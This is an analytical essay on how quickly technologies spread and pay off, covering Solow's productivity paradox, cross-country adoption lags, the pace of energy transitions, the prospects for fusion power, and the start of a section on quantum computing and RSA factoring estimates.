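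In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as Solow's paradox. American output per hour grew 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. David and Wright later developed the comparison, pointing out that personal computers at first made documents look better without changing how offices organised work. Large organisations often used them as little more than terminals for an existing mainframe, much as factories had used motors to turn existing shafts.

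A simpler explanation is that there were still too few computers to matter. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists this first among the proposed explanations. Oliner and Sichel (1994) concluded that nobody should have expected computer hardware to add much to growth in the 1980s, so the paradox was "more apparent than real".

Oliner and Sichel's later estimates, which Crafts reproduces, also include software, telecommunications equipment and efficiency gains in the industries that make all these products. The figures are percentage points of annual growth in American output per hour, outside farming:

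| Period | More information technology per worker | Efficiency gains in making it | Total from information technology | All growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 | 2.43 |

On this broader measure, information technology already accounted for half of productivity growth in Solow's time, but total growth was so low that few people noticed. Its contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points between the early and late 1990s, slightly more than productivity growth itself rose. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* reported an emerging consensus that both making and using the technology had contributed substantially.

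Even before the surge, computers added more to annual growth than steam ever had, contributing 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–1990 against steam's peak of 0.41. Part of the gap comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but computers would still be ahead after Crafts's rough correction of just under 0.2 points. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers so soon.

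*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that information technology still contributed significantly to productivity growth after 2004, but no longer gave it the boost it had between 1995 and 2004. Semiconductors were still improving rapidly, so a halt in the underlying technology can't explain the slowdown. Electricity's boost had been about as short. Productivity growth in American manufacturing fell back to just under 2 percent a year between 1929 and 1937, although the Great Depression makes those years hard to interpret.

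Falling prices may do little to speed up adoption. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that households adopted personal computers only about as quickly as they had adopted electricity, even though computer prices fell far faster. Many homes had to wait for power lines to reach them, whereas the main barrier to owning a computer was probably learning to use it.

The similarities between the two eras made Jovanovic and Rousseau optimistic. Writing in 2005, when the slowdown that Byrne and colleagues describe had already begun, they thought the full impact of information technology was still to come. They had previously predicted faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s.

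### Reading a timescale from three cases

Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam and about 40 for electricity, which might suggest that each new technology pays off faster than the last. But the count for steam starts with a patent, while the count for electricity starts with the first commercial power stations. Other reasonable starting points give different results:

| Technology | Starting point | Start of strong productivity effect | Years |
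|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850 | 81 |
| Electricity | Pearl Street power station, 1882 | 1919 | 37 |
| Electricity | One percent of power in the median manufacturing industry, 1894 | 1919 | 25 |
| Computers | Mainframes predict the result of a US election, 1952 | 1996 | 44 |
| Computers | One percent of capital in the median sector, 1971 | 1996 | 25 |

Computers were no faster than electricity on either count. The case for acceleration therefore depends almost entirely on steam, whose starting date is the least certain. Steam already supplied about 6 percent of Britain's measured horsepower in 1760, before Watt's patent. But so much of the economy still made no real use of it in 1870 that the median sector may not have reached one percent. A one-percent rule could therefore give starting dates more than a century apart, depending on whether we apply it to total horsepower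 or to the median sector.

The three cases are also not fully independent. Utilities made electricity cheap for American factories largely by using steam turbines, so electricity's success was partly due to steam.

Steam is enough to show that a technology can have almost no visible effect on productivity for sixty years and still matter a great deal later. But steam, electricity and computers all succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate the odds that a new technology will.

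David and Wright found that computers' share of the work done by business equipment had grown at almost exactly the same rate as the use of small electric motors between 1899 and 1914. They still refused to predict a productivity surge from this similarity, because the outcome would depend on business and policy decisions that nobody had yet made.

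## Cross-country data: two centuries of adoption lags

Steam, electricity and computers are a very small sample, and nearly all the figures for them come from Britain and the United States. Economists' main dataset on technology adoption is much broader, covering 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over the past 200 years (Comin and Mestieri, 2013, *Technology Diffusion*). It records amounts in use, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel from electric furnaces. Economists can use these records to estimate when a technology reached a country and how much the country went on to use it.

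### Late arrival and low use

In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949. That 41-year gap could mean that electricity reached Uruguay late, or that it arrived early and Uruguay used little of it. Economists measure these separately. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and the intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived.

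Records often begin years after a technology arrived, so nobody can simply look up the arrival date. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, instead estimated it from the way use grew afterwards. Without the adjustments for national income, their formula is roughly:

ln(amount in use) = level + trend × year + c × ln(year − arrival year)

The trend and c are the same in every country, while the level and the arrival year vary. The last term adds less to growth as time passes. If c is 1, it adds about 20 percentage points to annual growth five years after arrival, but only 2 after fifty years. A country where growth is slowing sharply therefore probably got the technology recently.

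A late start matters less over time, but using a technology less intensively leaves a lasting gap. Suppose a technology reaches country A in 1900 and country B in 1940, and both use it with the same intensity. With c at 1, A has five times as much of it as B in 1950 but only 1.7 times as much in 2000. Country C also gets the technology in 1900 but uses it half as intensively, so it has half as much as A in both years.

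In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) give steam and motor ships as an example. They estimate arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These dates come from the growth of merchant tonnage, not from records of each country's first steamship. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) is therefore misleading when it defines the lag as the time to a country's "first recorded adoption". (WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency.)

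Comin and Mestieri describe an attempt to fit logistic curves to the amount of a technology in use for 3,921 country-technology pairs. The attempt failed in 53 percent of cases, often because a logistic curve assumes a fixed ceiling, whereas the number of cars or computers per person can keep rising long after most people have one.

### Arrival dates converged, but use diverged

Comin and Hobijn applied their method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention on average. This adoption lag varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the 2008 version. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag was about four years shorter on average. Lags shortened throughout the two centuries, so neither digital technology nor globalisation after the Second World War can have started the trend.

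Differences in arrival dates accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries, according to their model. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, asked whether differences in use could account for much of the rest. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 42 years, close to the earlier figure. They also fitted separate trends for 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, and for everywhere else. Their trend lines imply the following:

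| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26% |

The gap between when rich and poor countries got new technologies shrank from 42 years to about 4, but the gap in how intensively they used them grew. A poor country could expect to get a technology invented in 1970 almost as soon as a rich country did, but to use it only about a quarter as intensively.

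Average incomes in Western countries were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put the trends in adoption lags and use into a growth model, the model reproduced about three-quarters of this widening. Late arrival of technologies contributed most to the widening in the nineteenth century, and low use contributed most in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged, and their result depends on how well the model describes technology's effect on income. Still, it suggests that a technology's arrival in a country is weak evidence that it has transformed the economy.

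### The WIPO study of 2026

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, updated this work for WIPO, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Across 31 technologies in 139 countries, they find a mean lag of 41 years. They describe a range from 2 years for 4G to 117 years for spindles, which twist thread on cotton-spinning machines, although their own results show a slightly longer lag of 119 years for ships.

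The type of technology alone explains about 58 percent of the variation in adoption lags, and the country alone explains about 28 percent. Together they explain 72 percent, less than the sum, because the two effects overlap in a dataset where some countries have records for many more technologies than others. The type of technology is therefore a better guide than the country to how long an invention will take to arrive. But the country still matters a great deal. Electricity took 19 years or less to reach the quickest tenth of countries and 71 years or more to reach the slowest tenth.

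Fink and colleagues then fitted a line to the lags by year of invention:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

The study dates electricity to 1882, 62 years after 1820, so its predicted adoption lag is e^(4.350 − 0.0111 × 62), or about 39 years. The predicted lag falls by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every 62 years. It falls faster in developing economies (1.22 percent a year) than in advanced ones (0.68 percent), which agrees with Comin and Mestieri's finding that arrival dates have converged.

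| Technology | Year of invention | Lag predicted by the line | Average estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 111 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 39 | 49 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 17.5 | 14 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | 17.5 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 14 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 13 | 6 |
| 4G | 2009 | 9.5 | 2 |

The line explains 47 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the lag, which is decent for a formula with one input, but some of the errors are very large. Part of the error for electricity comes from predicting an average of logarithms, which tends to give a lower figure than an ordinary average when lags vary widely. This can't explain the error for solar cells, because even the quickest countries took about 30 years to adopt them.

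### Why some new technologies are still slow

Solar cells and kidney transplants both date from 1954 in the study, but their average adoption lags differ by 42 years, so the year of invention is not enough to predict how fast a technology will spread.

WIPO puts most weight on infrastructure. Electric cars need charging points and enough grid capacity, and governments only recently began encouraging people to buy them. Solar and wind power need transmission lines and storage, though the history of energy technologies shows that cost matters too. By contrast, the generative AI system ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, because the internet was already in place. WIPO's chart of adoption lags includes generative AI, but its statistical analysis does not, because there isn't yet enough data to estimate a curve.

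This fits the theory that a technology spreads faster when it can run on equipment people already own. Hardware that needs new infrastructure still tends to spread slowly, but there are exceptions. Mobile phones needed new masts almost everywhere, yet their average lag was 14 years, exactly what the line predicts. Kidney transplants need surgeons and hospitals, and their lag was also 14 years. Perhaps people build infrastructure quickly when they badly want what it provides and have no good substitute, whereas a solar panel only supplies electricity that a coal plant could already supply.

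The comparison also depends on the dates researchers assign to inventions. Fink and colleagues date electric cars to a General Motors prototype of 1973, and their records of electric cars in use begin in 2010, 37 years later. The middle 80 percent of countries have lags of 36 to 38 years, so the average of 37 reflects little more than those two dates. It includes decades when hardly anyone could buy a good electric car, so it doesn't really measure how fast a finished product spreads.

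### How reliable the estimates are

Only 1,275 of the study's 2,233 estimates (57 percent) passed its quality checks. Fink and colleagues rejected an estimate if it put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, or if it was not statistically significant. They kept only 23 of 110 estimates for 2G and 20 of 117 for fertiliser.

Comin and Hobijn rejected about a third of their estimates and give three reasons. Some data are too noisy to show a curve, and some records begin so long after the technology arrived that the curve has already flattened. In some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war, the curve bends the wrong way. Judging by the study's country counts, about 69 percent of estimates for advanced economies passed its checks but only 54 percent of those for other countries did, so the averages represent poorer countries less well.

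Some estimates that passed are also doubtful. For tractors, the median, 90th and 99th percentile lags are all 69 years, which would mean that tractors reached about half of the countries in 1961. But 1961 is much more likely to be the year many countries' records begin. The formula cannot date arrival later than a country's first record, so estimates can cluster at that date, and the true lags may well be shorter.

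The method's main assumption, that c is the same in every country, holds up better. When Comin and Mestieri let c vary across countries, the new lags correlated at more than 0.9 with the old ones.

The evidence for a recent acceleration is weaker than it looks. Fink and colleagues report that lags fell by 0.92 percent with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7 percent for those invented afterwards. But the later technologies are all mobile networks (2G, 3G and 4G). The comparison shows that phone companies introduced each generation sooner than the one before, as might be expected when many of the masts and customers were already in place. It provides very little evidence about new medicines or power stations. Only 12 of the estimates behind the later trend come from advanced economies.

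Recent inventions also can't show long lags yet. The records end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 could show a lag of at most 14 years. The 4G average comes from only 32 countries, nearly all of which had it within about four years. Any country where 4G arrived much later is missing from the average. Likewise, a recent invention that is spreading slowly is unlikely to be in the dataset. These omissions probably make the long-run acceleration look somewhat stronger than it is, although they can't account for the fall from over a century for ships to 14 years for personal computers.

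The paper's abstract says that lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to "15 years (post-2000)". Only 3G and 4G date from after 2000, and their average lags are 7 and 2 years, or about 5 years if we pool the countries. The paper doesn't explain the 15-year figure, which may be mislabelled, since pooling everything invented since 1950 gives 16.5 years. Either way, 15 years is a poor estimate of how long a technology invented this century takes to reach a country.

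### Arrival is not saturation

In a blog post about the study, *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (2026), Fink and colleagues write that 4G "has spread globally in just 2 years". That figure is the average time until 4G arrived in a country, and a signal in a few districts of the capital could count as arrival. WIPO reports that in 2023 only 12 percent of Africans had access to 5G, the next generation, compared with 74 percent of Europeans.

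There is some evidence that technologies also spread faster within countries. WIPO summarises a study by Van den Bulte (2000) of 31 electrical household goods in the United States. In the middle of the twentieth century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation, and by the 1980s this took about half as long. Rising incomes were part of the reason. But a household can buy these goods and plug them in without anyone having to redesign a factory.

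Fink and colleagues also find that the gap in intensity of use has begun to close. Among technologies invented before 1990, intensity in developing economies relative to advanced economies fell by 0.29 percent with each later year of invention. Among those invented since, it rose by 1.2 percent a year, and for 4G it averaged 135 percent of the advanced-economy level. However, the later technologies are all mobile networks, and their use is measured by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The data therefore show that poorer countries have built networks quickly, but not that people there use them as much.

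The figures for actual use are less encouraging. The study's headline figure is that developing economies use technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones, but that average seems to include the advanced economies themselves. Without them, it is about 43 percent. The internet reached the average country in the sample only six years after its invention, but average intensity of use is 44 percent of the advanced-economy level.

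## Energy transitions and the prospects of fusion

Solar cells spread between countries unusually slowly, and energy researchers disagree about whether energy technologies must spread this slowly. The dispute matters for fusion, which has not yet supplied any electricity and would have to compete with existing power sources.

### How fast can an energy system change?

The energy scientist Vaclav Smil measures how long a new fuel takes to reach a given share of the world's energy. Coal took about 35 years to go from 5 to 25 percent, and oil about 40. Whole systems take longer, because engines, mines, railways and skills have to change along with the fuel. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, by Gross, Hanna and colleagues, cites an estimate of 80 to 130 years for a new cluster of energy technologies to dominate worldwide. The economist Roger Fouquet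 found that even for single uses of energy in Britain, such as lighting and heating, the fastest transition took about 30 years.

In 2016 Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, objected that some countries have moved much faster. His ten cases include improved cookstoves in China, nuclear power in France and Brazil's "flex-fuel" cars, which run on petrol or ethanol. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that he was comparing unlike things.

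Grubler and colleagues object partly because Sovacool treated a transition as complete at 25 percent of the market, whereas the historical studies he cited used 50 percent. To correct for this, they double his times, which gives 6 to 32 years for the rapid cases, against 47 to 69 years for the Western European transitions he compared them with. Doubling is only right for some starting points, though. On a logistic curve, moving the endpoint from 25 to 50 percent doubles the time for a transition that starts at 10 percent, but adds only about 31 percent for one that starts at 1 percent. With either correction, the rapid cases still take less time than the Western European ones.

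Sales of new equipment can change quickly, while the equipment people already own changes slowly. When American rules required catalytic converters, every new car had one within a year, but it took 10 years for 80 percent of cars on the road to have one and 20 years for 98 percent. In Brazil, flex-fuel models made up 90 percent of new car purchases by 2009. A year later they were only 40 percent of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18 percent of the energy used in the country's road transport.

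Grubler and colleagues also argue that speed depends on how much has to change at once. They support this with transport figures from the United States and the Soviet Union, which had very different economies but moved at similar speeds:

| Change | Years from 10 to 90 percent, US | Years from 10 to 90 percent, USSR |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 | 13 |
| Upgrading existing track | 26 | 27 |
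| Building the railway network | 54 | 37 |
| Building all transport networks | 80 | 80 |

Most of Sovacool's cases resemble the top row. A family that gets a better stove keeps the same kitchen.

France's nuclear programme is a stronger example of a fast energy transition, because reactors are large, complicated and expensive. The government committed to it in 1974, after the oil price shock, when nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of French electricity. About 15 years later it supplied roughly three-quarters. But France had some unusual advantages. A single state-owned utility ordered dozens of similar reactors, based on a design that an American company had already developed, and connected them to an existing grid, so consumers could keep using the same appliances.

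The 15 years also leave out the slow formative phase that every technology goes through, when engineers are still testing designs and few people have adopted any of them. Grubler and colleagues report that this phase lasted an average of 22 years for 16 energy technologies. Nuclear plants and jet aircraft got through it relatively quickly, and both had military customers around the Second World War who cared little about price. Grubler and colleagues accept that this might happen again, which is a partial concession to Sovacool.

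Gross and colleagues count from invention, which they define as the first laboratory test. They stop when a technology reaches a fifth of its own peak use in an early market. The median for 13 technologies was 32 years. For the nine consumer and end-use products it was 27 years, and for the four ways of generating electricity it was 43:

| Technology and country | Invention | First commercial supply | A fifth of peak capacity | Total years |
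|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Efficient gas turbines, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar panels, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |

Sovacool's fast case therefore took 39 years on this count, and most French reactors opened after the count ends. The figures also have weaknesses. European rules restricted gas-fired power from 1975 to 1990, which delayed the adoption of gas turbines. Where a technology is still growing, Gross and colleagues treat current capacity as its peak, so the end date shifts as capacity grows. German solar capacity has more than doubled since they wrote, and the same rule would now put its end date at about 2011. They also chose only technologies that succeeded.

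I think both sides of the dispute are right about their own cases. A country can replace one source of electricity with another in 15 years if someone else has already made the new source work and the grid is in place. Fusion could use the existing grid, but no one has yet made it work as a source of electricity.

### Fission, the closest precedent

Physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. A small Soviet plant supplied electricity to a grid in 1954, and annual nuclear output worldwide rose from roughly 3 terawatt-hours in 1960 to about 1,490 in 1985. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and the world now uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.) Fission's share of world electricity peaked at about 17.5 percent in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9 percent, mostly because total demand grew while nuclear output barely did.

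American utilities began cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 that people often blame for nuclear power's slowdown. The accidents did further damage, but demand for electricity was already growing more slowly than utilities had planned for, and interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a project that might take ten years to earn anything. Costs were also rising because designs kept changing, sometimes during construction, as regulators added safety requirements. Even in France, which had standard designs and a single buyer, later reactors cost more per kilowatt than earlier ones.

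France also ran out of room. Once reactors supplied three-quarters of its electricity, there was little left for new ones to replace.

Fission therefore passed every technical test that fusion still faces, but stalled because of money, politics and weak demand. Fusion might avoid some of these problems. A fusion reactor can't have a runaway chain reaction, and American regulators decided in 2023 to treat early fusion machines more like particle accelerators than fission reactors. But a fusion plant would still be a large construction project that earns nothing until it is finished.

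### Solar, which took off late

Solar power started much more slowly than fission. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, about 75 years after researchers found the underlying effect in selenium. Fifty years later, in 2004, solar generated only about 3 terawatt-hours worldwide, a level fission had reached 18 years after the Chicago reactor. Solar output then grew to about 2,100 terawatt-hours by 2024, or about 7 percent of the world's electricity.

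Manufacturers make solar panels in enormous numbers, so they get constant practice and can test an improvement within months. Buyers can start with panels on one roof. Reactor builders get far less practice, and each mistake costs far more. Governments also supported solar power, especially Germany's, which paid generously for solar electricity while it was still expensive.

In 2004, a forecaster could have pointed to fifty years of failure in solar power, which then grew rapidly. Slow progress in the past is therefore weak evidence against fusion. But solar's later growth gives little reason to expect the same of fusion, because the planned fusion plants are much more like fission reactors than solar panels.

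### Fusion at the end of 2026

Most fusion projects plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus and a fast neutron, which carries about 80 percent of the energy. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, so it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the plasma in place with magnets.

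"Net energy" usually refers to the gain, Q:

Q = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to heat the fuel

Only one machine has exceeded a gain of 1, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for CFS, which hopes to be next. That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, uses lasers instead of magnets. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule that released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment returned about 1 percent of the energy it used.

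A power plant needs a gain much higher than 1, because it loses energy in heating the plasma and again in turning heat into electricity. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. It will not generate electricity, but turbines that converted 40 percent of its fusion heat would yield about 200 megawatts. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) suggests that the machine may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. Engineers designing a power plant would try much harder to cut that consumption, but a gain of 10 doesn't guarantee a surplus.

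**SPARC** is a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is assembling in Massachusetts. Its main innovation is stronger magnets. If plasma pressure rises in proportion to the pressure the magnets can hold, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's design field is 12.2 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so SPARC could in principle produce about 28 times as much power from the same volume, which is why it can be much smaller than ITER.

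The company built a large prototype magnet in 2021 and has since tested 13 of the production magnets that will surround the plasma, with consistent results. SPARC is designed for a gain above 10, which leaves a wide margin over 1. In August 2026 Shankland wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", beginning with low-power tests. The company had earlier aimed for 2025.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems next wants to build ARC, a power plant in Virginia that would produce about 400 megawatts of electricity. In June, the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). These should catch errors in the design, but SPARC will be the most informative test.

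ITER has made good progress recently after a very poor start. Construction began in 2010, with first plasma planned for 2018. The project later moved that date to 2025, then replaced the schedule with a new plan in 2024. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), the crew placed the seventh of the machine's nine main sections in November, about six months ahead of the new plan. They still have to weld the sections into a sealed chamber.

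ITER (2024) points out that the new plan delays the important experiments by less than the headline dates imply. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 would have been a brief test of little scientific value. The new plan delays full magnetic energy by three years and deuterium-tritium operation by four.

| Machine | Event | Date | Type of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Starts operating | "In coming months", as of August 2026 | Company target |
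| ARC | Delivers power to the grid | Early 2030s | Company target |
| ITER | Last section in place | By mid-2027 | Project schedule |
| ITER | Starts research operation | 2034 | Project schedule |
| ITER | Reaches full magnetic energy | 2036 | Project schedule |
| ITER | Starts using deuterium and tritium | 2039 | Project schedule |

If everyone keeps to these dates, a private company will be selling fusion electricity several years before ITER burns its intended fuel. Sales would begin about a decade after the first net gain in 2022, similar to the twelve years between the Chicago reactor and the Soviet plant. I would not rely much on the early 2030s date, since ARC depends on a machine that has yet to produce results.

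Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30 percent of all capital raised by the fusion industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). That implies an industry total of about $13 billion, a little over half of the €22 billion that Voltgrid News gives as the cost of ITER. Nobody seems to have a firm figure for ITER's cost. Physics World reported that its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, declined to give an overall cost when he announced that the 2024 delay would add €5 billion.

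### What engineers still have to solve

SPARC could exceed its target for gain and still leave the hardest parts of a power plant untested.

Tritium is probably the most awkward of them. It is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and hardly any exists in nature. The civilian stock is perhaps 25 to 30 kilograms, mostly a by-product of Canadian-designed fission reactors. A plant like ARC, running at roughly a gigawatt of fusion power, would burn about 50 kilograms a year, so it has to make its own. Designers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers add materials such as beryllium or lead that release extra neutrons.

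No one has yet run a full breeding blanket on a fusion machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) that it had joined a British government programme on the problem.

Tritium breeding also limits how fast a fusion industry can grow, because each new plant needs a starting stock. Suppose that stock is 5 kilograms. A plant that burns 50 kilograms a year and breeds 5 percent more than it burns produces a surplus of 2.5 kilograms a year, enough to start another plant every two years. If it breeds only 2 percent more, accumulating the stock takes five years, or longer with radioactive decay.

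The neutrons also damage whatever they hit, knocking atoms out of place in the steel, making it brittle and leaving it radioactive. Engineers can estimate how long a wall will last, but they have no facility that reproduces years of neutrons at fusion energies. ITER changed its inner wall to tungsten in the 2024 plan. The project sensibly assessed that choice with modelling and help from other tokamaks (Barabaschi, 2025), but those machines produce a far smaller dose of neutrons than a power plant would. A plant that has to stop for months to replace its walls will sell less electricity.

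Nobody can know what fusion power will cost before building a few plants. Suppose a 400-megawatt plant costs $4 billion and its owner repays that over 30 years at 8 percent interest. The repayments alone would come to about $115 per megawatt-hour. New solar farms produce electricity for around $40 to $50 per megawatt-hour on average, though only in daylight. Buyers who need steady power could still choose fusion, but its costs would have to fall a long way before it made electricity cheaper.

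### From one plant to a tenth of the world's electricity

A 400-megawatt plant running 88 percent of the time would produce about 3.1 terawatt-hours a year. Supplying a tenth of the world's electricity, about 3,100 terawatt-hours a year, would take about 1,000 such plants. Going from 1 plant to 1,000 takes about ten doublings.

The total time is ten times the doubling time. The dates below assume that the first plant opens in 2033, in line with the company's target for ARC:

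| Doubling time | Years for ten doublings | Date reached | Comparable growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 2053 | Solar from 2004 to 2024 (2.1 years) |
| 3 years | 30 | 2063 | Fission from 1960 to 1985 (2.8 years) |
| 5 years | 50 | 2083 | Fission from 1975 to 1985 (4.9 years) |
| 10 years | 100 | 2133 | Growth of 7 percent a year |

A doubling time of three years is a reasonable central case for an energy technology that succeeds. Gross and colleagues cite a finding that new energy sources grew by about 25 percent a year in their early decades, which means they doubled every 3.1 years. They also cite climate scenarios that cap the growth of any one technology at 15 percent a year, or a doubling every five years.

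Thirty years is still optimistic in some respects. If electricity demand grows by 3 percent a year from the day the first plant opens, reaching a tenth of it takes about 34 years. The start could also be slower. Researchers often treat a technology's formative phase as ending at 2.5 percent of its eventual market, which here would be 25 plants. Doubling every three years reaches that point in 14 years, but the historical average is 22. If the first 25 plants take 22 years and the number then doubles every three years, the total is 38 years.

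Growth may also slow near the end. The study that found 25 percent growth also found that growth stopped being exponential once a source supplied about 1 percent of the world's energy. For fusion, that would be 250 to 550 plants, depending on how we convert electricity into an equivalent amount of fuel. If the industry then kept building at a constant rate, the expansion would take 31 to 37 years instead of 30.

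I find the last doubling the hardest to picture. It would mean opening about 170 fusion plants a year for three years, or 68 gigawatts annually, while fission additions peaked at a little over 30 gigawatts a year in the mid-1980s. Solar already adds about as much yearly output as this would require, but it does so with factory-made panels.

Fission also shows how badly extrapolating from a steady doubling time can mislead. World nuclear output doubled nine times between 1960 and 1985, starting from about the output of one ARC plant. At that pace, it would have doubled again by 1988. Four decades after 1985, it is about 2,800 terawatt-hours a year, still short of the tenth doubling.

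## Quantum computing and synthetic biology: milestones, costs and products

Fusion researchers have passed many technical milestones without selling any electricity. Quantum computing is in a similar position, since companies rent out machines mainly to people researching what the machines might do. Synthetic biology is further along, with products of genetic engineering on sale since 1982. People in both fields usually measure progress by milestones and falling costs, so their histories help show whether such measures predict how widely people will use a technology.

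### From Feynman to error correction

In 1981 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that ordinary computers simulate quantum systems very badly, because the information needed to describe such a system grows exponentially with its size. He proposed building computers out of quantum parts instead. Paul Benioff had already described a quantum model of computation, and in 1985 David Deutsch defined a universal quantum computer.

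The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A full description of 300 qubits takes 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but measuring the qubits yields only 300 ordinary bits. A quantum computer therefore can't just try every answer and pick the right one. The algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel through interference, and researchers know how to do this efficiently for only some problems.

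Peter Shor found the most famous example in 1994, an algorithm for factoring large numbers. To factor 21, we can divide successive powers of 2 by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length six. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2³, or 8. The numbers on either side, 7 and 9, share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. For a number with hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the pattern's length in a reasonable time, but a quantum computer could find it through interference. RSA, a common form of encryption, is secure only if factoring is hard. The usual benchmark is RSA-2048, which uses numbers 2,048 bits long.

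Qubits are fragile, and many physicists doubted that a large quantum computer could ever work. Research on error correction in 1995 and 1996 answered this objection in theory by showing that reliable computation is possible if the hardware's error rate stays below a threshold (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*).

A physical qubit is a single device, such as an atom or a small superconducting circuit. A logical qubit spreads one qubit's worth of information over many physical qubits, and repeated checks reveal errors without disturbing that information. For the surface code, the best-studied scheme, a rule of thumb gives the error rate per round of checks:

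logical error rate ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, and d is the code's "distance", which sets how many errors it can withstand. Each logical qubit needs about 2d² physical qubits. If p is 0.1 percent, increasing the distance from 5 to 25 raises the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 50 to 1,250 and cuts the error rate from one in 10,000 rounds to one in 100 trillion. If p is above 1 percent, adding qubits increases the error rate.

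### The shrinking estimate for RSA-2048

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. Both estimates assume a flat grid of qubits, each linked to its neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1 percent and a round of error checks every microsecond.

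Under the rule of thumb, Gidney's design would need about 2.4 million physical qubits. It has about 1,400 logical qubits, and over a five-day run there are about 600 trillion chances for one to fail. That calls for a distance of around 29, which takes 1,682 physical qubits per logical qubit. Gidney gets below a million partly by packing idle logical qubits into a denser code. He also breaks the arithmetic into many small calculations that reuse the same workspace.

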